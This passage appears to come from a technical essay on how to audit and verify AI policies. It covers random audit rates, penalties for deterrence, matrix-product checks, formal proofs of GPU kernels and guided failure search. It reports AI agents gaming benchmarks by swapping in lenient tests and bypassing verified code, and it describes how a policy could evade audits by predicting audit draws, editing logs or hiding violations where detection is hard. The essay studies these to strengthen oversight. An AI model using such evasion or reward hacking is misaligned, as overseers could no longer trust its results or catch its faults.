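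Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues replaced ln(R) with the Littlestone dimension in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021). Suppose someone asks whether items belong to an unknown set in the family, choosing each item based on the earlier answers. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of questions they can ask such that every possible sequence of answers fits some set in the family.

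If each set contains just one action, the Littlestone dimension is 1 however many actions there are. An auditor could therefore estimate how often the policy takes each action from a sample whose size doesn't depend on the number of actions, even if there are a million. For the sets "all numbers up to b", the dimension is 19 when there are a million numbers and grows without limit as the range expands, which explains why the attack needs such a large range. Alon and colleagues proved that a sample of fixed size can represent streams of any length in this game if and only if the Littlestone dimension is finite. They also showed that the sample can be much smaller, growing roughly as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², if it only has to include something from every set that makes up at least a share ε of the stream.

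Woodruff and Zhou point out that the adversary in this game has full access to the sampler's internal state. An auditor therefore needs to hide only future draws from the policy, and can let it see past audits.

### Learning from audited actions

Audits can also provide training feedback. Paul Christiano (2016), in *Handling adversarial errors*, considered a system that learns from a randomly chosen 1% of its decisions. Theorems about learning often limit the number of mistakes a system makes, but the limit covers only mistakes that receive feedback. This system would make, on average, 100 bad decisions for each one that receives feedback, so a guarantee of at most ten mistakes allows about 1,000 bad decisions. Christiano considered this the biggest reason to examine a substantial share of decisions.

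The feedback also has to continue. If a developer trains a system for a month and then releases a fixed version, the system can repeat the same error indefinitely, because nothing corrects it.

Christiano also showed how the effective audit rate can be much lower than it seems. Suppose a system has to determine whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even, and the overseer can't count them. The overseer asks about each half of the range, checks that the answers are consistent, and repeats this on a randomly chosen half until one number is left to check by hand. If the system wrongly classifies 1 as prime and is right about every other number, its final answer is wrong but all its answers are consistent. Only the check on the number 1 would reveal the error, and the overseer reaches it about once in 8,000 attempts. Christiano concluded that overseers need a way to focus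 on the cases most likely to contain surprises.

Alignment researchers have debated whether random audits remove the need for identically distributed data or provide it. Those who thought audits removed the need argued that training and deployment can never match completely, because a policy might respond to how much time has passed or to news that someone has factored a famous large number. Random checks of the policy's real outputs, they said, would still give a guarantee. Critics replied that random selection splits the real outputs into examined and unexamined groups with the same distribution, so the standard theorem still applies. Both sides accepted that the guarantee holds even if the training data matches neither group, although a policy trained on similar data will probably perform better.

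The critics are right about a batch of outputs that already exists. But the escape bound requires even fewer assumptions for a policy that adapts between audits. The policy's actions need not follow a fixed distribution or be independent of one another, as long as each check is drawn independently of everything that happened before it.

### When audits deter violations

The deterrence condition from inspection games also applies to audits, with the audit rate a as the detection probability. A violation that gains G if undetected and loses P if caught earns (1 − a)·G − a·P on average, so it has no expected benefit when a ≥ G/(G + P). With a 1% audit rate, the penalty has to be at least 99 times the gain. In the million-state case, a step in a faulty state earns up to 50 points more than an ordinary one, so the penalty for each caught step would have to be 4,950 points.

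This calculation assumes that a caught violation earns nothing. *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games* (Chen, Hu and Jiang, 2022) models attacks on databases, where the attacker keeps the gain even when an audit follows. The condition then becomes a ≥ G/P, so a 1% audit rate needs a penalty of at least 100 times the gain.

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes making the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. In one example, an AI system writes an essay using a library too large for its overseer to search. The overseer compares the essay with a few randomly chosen books and imposes a very large penalty if it finds plagiarism. If the system knows it has plagiarised a book in the library, it should expect to lose by submitting the essay.

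The method works less well when the system is unsure whether it has broken a rule. The system might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because an essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble an existing book by accident. Saunders also warns that large penalties encourage a system to choose actions for which any violation would be hard to detect.

The auditor also has to commit to the audit rate. As Spengler recounts, Becker showed that a maximum penalty with minimal detection effort gives the best deterrence, but Tsebelis found that this fails when inspectors respond to incentives too. Suppose an audit costs c and catching a violation is worth b to the auditor. The auditor is indifferent between auditing and not when the violation rate is c/b, which doesn't depend on the penalty. In equilibrium, a higher penalty leads to fewer audits but not to fewer violations.

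Even with a fixed audit rate, a trained policy may not respond to the expected penalty. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy according to the rewards it has received, so an announced penalty has no direct effect. If a policy commits 50 violations during training and the auditor examines 1% of actions, there is a 61% chance that none is penalised. Training would then reinforce the violations, even though their average reward, including penalties, might be negative. With many more violations, close to 1% would be penalised, and training would start to discourage them.

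A model that can reason about its situation might respond to a penalty it has never received. Saunders's proposal relies on this, since it assumes the system correctly understands how the overseer calculates its reward. A policy that no longer learns after deployment can't adjust to new penalties, so audits would deter it only if it already behaves as though violations will be penalised.

### What can still go wrong

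From a clean audit, we can bound how many violations the policy has probably committed, but not the chance that its next action will be one. A policy could obey the limit for 300,000 actions and break it on every action after that. If the audits continue at 1%, then on average at most 99 of the new violations will still go undetected before an audit catches one.

This is useful only if the developer can tolerate that many violations. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes a setting in which no small number of decisions matters much, so developers can correct a system before it does serious damage. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do and h the number of decisions between collecting data and deploying a retrained model. The aim is to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a model that does what its designers want, on the order of ρ·h·√T. The loss can never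 exceed ρ·T, so this limit is an improvement only when T is larger than about h². If h is 1,000, T must be larger than about a million. Standard theorems give such a limit for simpler learning problems, but for neural networks Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect one.

This setting does not cover a single irreversible act. At a 1% audit rate, audits miss it 99% of the time, and even an audit that catches it comes after the harm. If no violation does more harm than H and the audit rate is a, the expected harm up to and including the first caught violation is at most H/a, or 100 times H at a 1% rate. When H is so large that this bound is unacceptable, the auditor has to examine every action that could do that much harm before it takes effect.

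Detection speed can matter even when the harm is reversible at first. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models arms-control inspections that must find a violation within a critical time. If a policy can commit 50 violations before the damage becomes permanent, a 1% audit has only a 39% chance of catching at least one of them in time.

Auditors also have to recognise a violation when they inspect it. If they recognise only a tenth of the violations they examine, a 1% audit rate works like one of 0.1%, and up to 999 violations can escape, on average, before auditors catch one. If they never recognise a certain kind of violation, any number can escape. Christiano describes how a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand. Auditors could ask the policy to justify each action, but this helps only if they find correct justifications more convincing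 than false ones.

Finally, the policy must not be able to predict the draws. An auditor who examines every hundredth action has an audit rate of 1%, but a policy that counts its actions can commit violations on the other 99 indefinitely. The same can happen if the policy can work out the output of the auditor's random-number generator. If the policy can only partly predict the draws, the a in the escape bound is the lowest audit probability of any action, given what the policy knows when it acts. The auditor also needs a complete record that the policy can't edit, because a policy that can delete log entries could remove a violation before the auditor draws.

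## When can a guarantee cover every input?

A random audit can come too late if a single violation does irreversible harm. Ruling out that violation in advance requires a worst-case guarantee, which covers every input the policy could reach and so holds however the policy adapts. Developers can get one by enforcing the limit while the system runs or by proving that no input breaks it. Random checks can come close to this guarantee only if every harmful fault would show up in a large share of the checks.

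### Enforcing the limit

The simplest method is to correct any output that breaks the limit, which only requires the designers to know the right range. Clipping a reward function to [0,1] replaces every value above 1 with 1 and every value below 0 with 0. No input can then break the limit, whatever network calculates the reward and whatever policy trains on it.

In the million-state example, however, a faulty state still returns 1 after clipping, the highest reward available. Suppose ordinary states return at most 0.7. Over 100 steps, a policy that avoids the faulty states earns at most 70, while one that reaches a faulty state in 20 steps and stays there earns at least 80. Training would still lead the policy to the faulty states, because the reward there is wrong even though it is within the limit.

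The designers could instead return 0 whenever the original value is out of range. The policy would then get no reward for reaching the faulty states. This works only because the fault pushed the reward out of range. If the faulty states had returned 0.95, neither rule would have changed the reward.

Developers can enforce limits on actions in the same way if a program can detect a violation before it takes effect. For example, a payment system can block every transfer above a fixed sum. A limit such as "no harmful advice" is harder to enforce because the program would need to detect such advice, and a learned classifier would make mistakes on some inputs.

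### Checking a grid when the function is smooth

If the quantity under test changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, a check at one point also bounds its value at every nearby point. A finite number of checks can then cover a continuous domain.

Suppose each input is d numbers between 0 and 1, so the inputs fill a d-dimensional unit cube. The checker divides this cube into small cubes with sides of length h and tests the centre of each. No point in a small cube is more than h√d/2 from its centre, so the value at any point is at most L·h√d/2 above the value at the centre. If the value at every centre is at least m below the limit, and L·h√d/2 is no larger than m, the limit holds everywhere. The checker therefore needs L√d/(2m) points, rounded up, along each side of the unit cube. The table shows how many test points this requires for L = 1 and m = 0.05.

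| Dimensions | Points along each side | Total checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 225 |
| 3 | 18 | 5,832 |
| 5 | 23 | 6.4 million |
| 10 | 32 | about 10^15 |

The guarantee has no failure probability δ, and it holds even if the policy adapts to the grid. But the number of tests grows too quickly with dimension for most learned systems. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid whose starting pose has 47 dimensions. Trying two values in each dimension would take 2^47 tests, or about 140 trillion.

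Random sampling also needs far more draws as the dimension grows. If the quantity exceeds the limit by more than 0.05 at some point and L is 1, it exceeds the limit at every point within a distance of 0.05. In two dimensions, this region covers at least 0.2% of the square, even if the point is in a corner. If about 1,500 uniform draws all stay within the limit, we can therefore be 95% confident that the quantity never exceeds it by more than 0.05. In ten dimensions, the same conclusion takes about 10^16 draws.

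The checker also needs a value of L that holds everywhere. In the million-state example, the reward jumps from at most 1 to 50 when the agent enters a faulty state. Estimating L from reward changes between sampled states would usually miss that jump, as the original check did. For many neural networks, multiplying bounds for the separate layers gives a safe value, but it is often far larger than any rate of change the network actually shows. If L is 100 instead of 1, the two-dimensional grid grows from 225 points to about two million. Smoothness is even less useful for text, where one extra word can reverse the meaning of a request.

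### Checking a matrix product

For some calculations, algebra makes every error easy to detect without any assumption about smoothness. The standard example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1977 method for checking the product of two matrices.

Suppose a server returns an n × n matrix C as the supposed product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The checker draws a vector r whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then calculates A(Br) and Cr and accepts C if they are equal. A correct C always passes, and a wrong C fails with probability at least 1/2.

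To prove this, let E = AB − C, so that C passes exactly when every entry of Er is zero. If C is wrong, E has a nonzero entry e in some row i and column j. Entry i of Er is e·r_j plus terms that depend only on the other entries of r. With those other entries fixed, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes the sum by e, so at most one of the two values makes it zero. Since r_j is equally likely to be either, the sum is zero with probability at most 1/2.

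A wrong C has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing the check with all 20 independent vectors. The bound does not depend on how many entries are wrong, where they are or how large the errors are.

An ordinary test calculates some entries of AB directly and compares them with C. If n is 1,000 and one of C's million entries is wrong, testing 3,000 random entries takes about three million multiplications and finds the error with probability 0.3%. Testing with a single random vector takes no more work and finds the error with probability at least 50%, because each entry of Er depends on a whole row of E.

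The proof requires C to be fixed before the checker draws r. A server that knew r in advance could put all its errors in a column where r has a 0, and the check would miss them. The system in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore fixes the claimed product before it draws its secret vector. As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) explain in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the bound of 1/2 then holds whatever happened earlier in the exchange.

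The chance of missing an error is even lower if the entries of r come from a larger set. With arithmetic modulo a prime p, a check with one random vector misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/p. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) applies such checks to every layer of a simple neural network. With k random vectors per layer, the chance of accepting a wrong result is at most the number of layers divided by p^k for every input. For 100 layers, a 31-bit prime and one vector per layer, this bound is about one in 20 million.

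These checks confirm only that the server ran the network correctly. A policy that breaks its limit would still pass, because its matrix products are correct.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc extend the idea to people who question a language model about an answer. They require each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. Suppose the model claims that a conference schedule meets 20 requirements. If the schedule breaks at least one, checking a random requirement has at least a 5% chance of exposing this, and 59 such checks have at least a 95% chance. But a reviewer who wrongly fails 1% of checks on a correct schedule would reject it 45% of the time over 59 checks. If a model does the checking, it needs a similar bound for every strategy the answering model could use, because a checker with high average accuracy can still fail on answers that exploit its weaknesses.

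### Encoding data so that small damage is harmless

Cloud storage customers face a similar problem when they want to check, without downloading their files, that a server still holds them. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) describes the standard method, called provable data possession. The customer attaches a tag to each block of a file before uploading it, and later asks the server to prove that it holds a random selection of blocks. The server combines those blocks into one short reply that the customer can check against the tags.

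*Secure Cloud Storage Protocols with Data Dynamics Using Secure Network Coding Techniques* (2016) gives the probability that l random checks detect corruption as 1 − (1 − β)^l, where β is the share of blocks the server has corrupted. With 1% corruption, checking 460 blocks is enough for a 99% chance of detection, however large the file is. If the server has corrupted only one block in a million, the same 460 checks have less than a 0.05% chance of finding it, and the lost block might contain something essential.

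Customers can solve this by storing the file with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant blocks that can be used to rebuild missing ones. If the code can repair any loss of up to 1%, the server has to damage more than 1% of the blocks to make any data unrecoverable, and 460 random checks will almost certainly detect that. Proofs of retrievability combine random checks with such codes. *Green* (2011) applies the same reasoning to file sharing, where a downloader checks just enough random blocks to catch an attacker who has damaged more than the code can repair. The code requires extra storage, since at least about 1% of the stored blocks must be redundant to repair a 1% loss.

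Codes can also reduce the computation needed to check a language model's calculations. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who sends a prompt to a powerful server and wants to confirm that it ran the right model. Most of the work is multiplying a matrix by a vector. Freivalds' method doesn't help directly, because multiplying the matrix by a random vector takes as much work as the original calculation. The user could check a random t of the result's m entries, but would miss a single wrong entry with probability 1 − t/m, which is 99.4% for 100 checks of 16,384 entries.

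Merbaum and colleagues apply an error-correcting code to the result, which turns even one wrong entry into many. For example, if every possible error affects at least 10% of the encoded entries, the probability that 100 random checks all miss it is at most 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. The user still has to encode each result, but this is quick with a suitable code. Encoding the matrix is slow, but anyone can do it in advance because the matrix is public and doesn't depend on the prompt.

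With this method, a laptop received 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model that it could not run. Anthropic's FlashProve system, which produces a cryptographic proof, takes 58.8 seconds on a high-end processor to prove one token from the same model. Merbaum and colleagues' method requires exact integer arithmetic, so they had to round the model's numbers to integers. This changed its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by about 0.2%.

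*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) shows how many checks are needed without a code. In its example, a company compresses a published language model, and a checker recalculates random pieces of the compressed file to confirm that the company changed nothing else. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million pieces. If an attacker altered 1,000 of them, the checker needs to recalculate about 81,000 pieces for a 95% chance of detection. If the attacker altered only one, the same chance requires nearly 26 million pieces, which is almost the whole file.

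### Making every harmful fault visible

Random checks work well in these cases because every harmful fault affects at least a fixed share of the checks, which is the same as requiring B to have a minimum size.

| What is under test | Smallest harmful fault | Share of random checks that reveal it | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million states with no known structure | One faulty state | 0.0001% | 3 million |
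| A smooth function on a square, with L = 1 | Exceeding the limit by 0.05 | At least 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| A file with a code that repairs 1% losses | Damage to 1% of blocks | 1% | 299 |
| A matrix product, using Freivalds' method | One wrong entry | At least 50% | 5 |

The smoothness condition is an assumption about the function, whereas Freivalds' method and the storage code create the property they need. The storage code works because the customer encodes the file before the server can damage it. Developers have no comparable way to encode a trained policy's behaviour. A policy can give a harmful answer to one prompt and leave all its other answers unchanged, so checks on those answers may not reveal the fault.

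### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every input without running the program. The prover writes a specification that states mathematically what the program should do, and a proof checker confirms that the code meets it.

Martínez and Sorensen (*The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, 2026) used AI agents to write verified GPU kernels for all 100 tasks in the first level of KernelBench. The agents used Kuiper, a programming framework that checks proofs before it produces GPU code. Each kernel came with a proof that it does not access the wrong memory, that its parallel threads do not interfere, and that it performs the intended calculation.

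For simple tasks such as ReLU, the specification requires exactly the right output for every input, including negative numbers, so no kernel with GPT-5.5's shortcut could meet it. Martínez and Sorensen count 14 tasks with exact specifications in their main results and 22 in their appendix.

The remaining specifications are approximate. They require a formula that would be correct without rounding, but they don't limit the rounding error. Martínez and Sorensen chose this approach because adding numbers in a different order can change the result. One simple kernel for multiplying a matrix by a vector used a correct formula but differed from the benchmark's answer by 53.5. Adding the same products more carefully reduced the difference to about 0.03. Both versions meet the approximate specification. GPT-5.5's variance kernel presumably would too, since its algebra was right and only its precision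 was poor.

Martínez and Sorensen also found faults that the benchmark's tests missed. For softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, the correct outputs were all below 0.00001, while the tests allowed errors of 0.0001. A kernel that filled in only half the outputs passed, as did one that stored every output in the wrong place. Proving that a kernel meets the right specification would rule out both faults.

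The proofs leave out several things:

- They do not cover speed, and most of the kernels are slower than hand-optimised code.
- Small programs that connect the kernels to the rest of the computer are unverified.
- The researchers left a few technical lemmas unproved because they were tedious to prove by hand.
- The guarantee depends on the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware working correctly.

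Early on, some agents also tried to avoid the work by submitting programs that called PyTorch's existing function, bypassed the verified kernel or replaced the benchmark's tests with more lenient ones. An agent could instead prove that its kernel met a specification too weak to matter. The researchers banned the shortcuts they found, searched the code for commands that skip a proof and had a person review the results. Reviewing a short specification is easier than anticipating every way a kernel might fail, but the guarantee still depends on that review being right.

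Even experts may leave important details out of a specification. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) gives the example of a kernel described as supporting FP8, an 8-bit number format. At least four designs fit that description, and their results can differ by more than 1%. The paper proposes written contracts that state which inputs a kernel accepts, what it should calculate, how much error is allowed and how to test it. These tests still use random inputs, so passing them does not prove that the kernel meets its contract on every input.

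### Can anyone prove such properties of a large network?

There is no fast general method for proving that a neural network stays within a limit, because networks can compute logical formulas. If x and y are each 0 or 1, for example, ReLU(x + y − 1) equals 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − x swaps 0 and 1. Deciding whether a logical formula can ever be true is a famously hard problem, and deciding whether any input pushes a network's output above a limit is at least as hard.

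In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) applies this kind of argument to AI safety, arguing that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete even if some error is allowed. This means that a single counterexample can prove a policy unsafe, but there may be no short proof that a safe policy is safe. The argument assumes that the policy must be safe on every input and that the network can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs. Yao concludes that developers must limit what AI systems can do, accept some risk that nobody can verify, or find new safety methods.

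This conclusion goes further than the complexity result supports. The result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to verify, especially if its developers designed it with a proof in mind. Similarly, no algorithm can verify every computer program, but Martínez and Sorensen obtained proofs for 100 kernels because the agents wrote code that suited the proofs.

Specifying the right property may be a bigger obstacle. ReLU can be defined in one line, but nobody has a formula that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. Yao similarly points out that developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules they want a system to follow. For now, proving something about a small program around the network is often more practical. A proof that a clipping function always returns a number between 0 and 1 takes a few lines, and it holds for any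 network whose output passes through that function.

### Searching for failures

When a proof is infeasible, checkers can search for violations instead of drawing inputs at random. This can find violations much faster, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that none exist.

Uesato and colleagues developed such a search in 2018 for their racing car and humanoid. The finished agents failed too rarely to show where the problems were, so the researchers trained a second network on failures from earlier, weaker versions of the agents. This network predicted how likely the agent was to fail from a given starting condition. The search generated many starting conditions and ran the agent only on those with the highest predicted risk.

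| Agent | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes to find a failure, guided search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

The figures are medians over five agents. The method assumes that earlier agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient when this assumption does not hold. An adapting policy may break the assumption, because training tends to remove the failures that checks can find and leave others in place.

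Uesato and colleagues also used the predictions to estimate how often each agent fails under D. They tested risky starting conditions more often and gave each failure found there less weight to compensate. At 95% confidence, estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The estimate is correct on average as long as every starting condition could be selected. But if the predictor greatly underestimates the risk of some failures, the search will rarely test them, and most estimates will be too low. The method also estimates only D(B), so even a perfect result would not give Q(B).

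In Lin and colleagues' method, a person first decides which starting conditions make the task hardest, such as a high initial speed. The method then prioritizes those conditions while spreading its tests across the whole domain. It doesn't need data from earlier agents. The researchers tried it on four simulated agents that each failed in fewer than 0.3% of random tests.

| Task | Tests to the first failure, random testing | Tests to the first failure, hard cases first |
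|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 492 | 63 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 533 | 70 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 2,177 | 444 |
| Walking humanoid | 1,261 | 525 |

These are averages over 20 runs. On the hill task, the failures were not quite where the researchers had expected, and another method that followed low rewards needed only 96 tests. In three of the tasks, the researchers compared agents trained with different algorithms and found that many failures clustered in the expected regions. The method was much less efficient at finding the others, which were isolated points elsewhere.

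Checkers can also search for faults in the verifier. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, first asked three AI models to cheat on 1,968 computer tasks. The models found ways to pass 323 of them, or 16%, without doing the work. The researchers then built a loop of three steps to repair such verifiers:

1. A hacker model tries to pass the verifier without solving the task.
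2. A fixer model changes the verifier to block the exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the change only if the solver still passes.

On KernelBench, the loop reduced the success rate of 133 attacks based on published exploits from 62% to zero. The success rate of attacks that a stronger model devised without hints fell from 76% to zero. The loop was less effective on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where the success rate fell from 50% to 39% for known exploits and from 39% to 17% for attacks without hints.

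The zero on KernelBench applies to a fixed set of attacking kernels, which the researchers generated once and ran against each version of the verifier, so the attacks could not adapt to the repairs. The hacker inside the loop did adapt, and it was still finding new exploits when the researchers stopped after 14 rounds. The evaluation also used only a matrix multiplication task, so it does not show whether the repaired verifier would catch the ReLU shortcut.

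Repairs can also block honest work. On KernelBench, the solver was a single reference solution that did not use a standard function for loading custom GPU code. The fixer blocked that function, and the final verifier rejected every honest solution the researchers tried. After two of the defences were relaxed, the verifier accepted at least 92% of honest solutions and still stopped all the attacks. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest solutions that passed fell from 76% to 65%.

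Some verifiers cannot be fixed by improving how they check the final state. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the test environment, the result looks exactly the same as an ordinary deletion. To distinguish the two, the benchmark's designers would have to record what the agent does or give the verifier access to the underlying disk.
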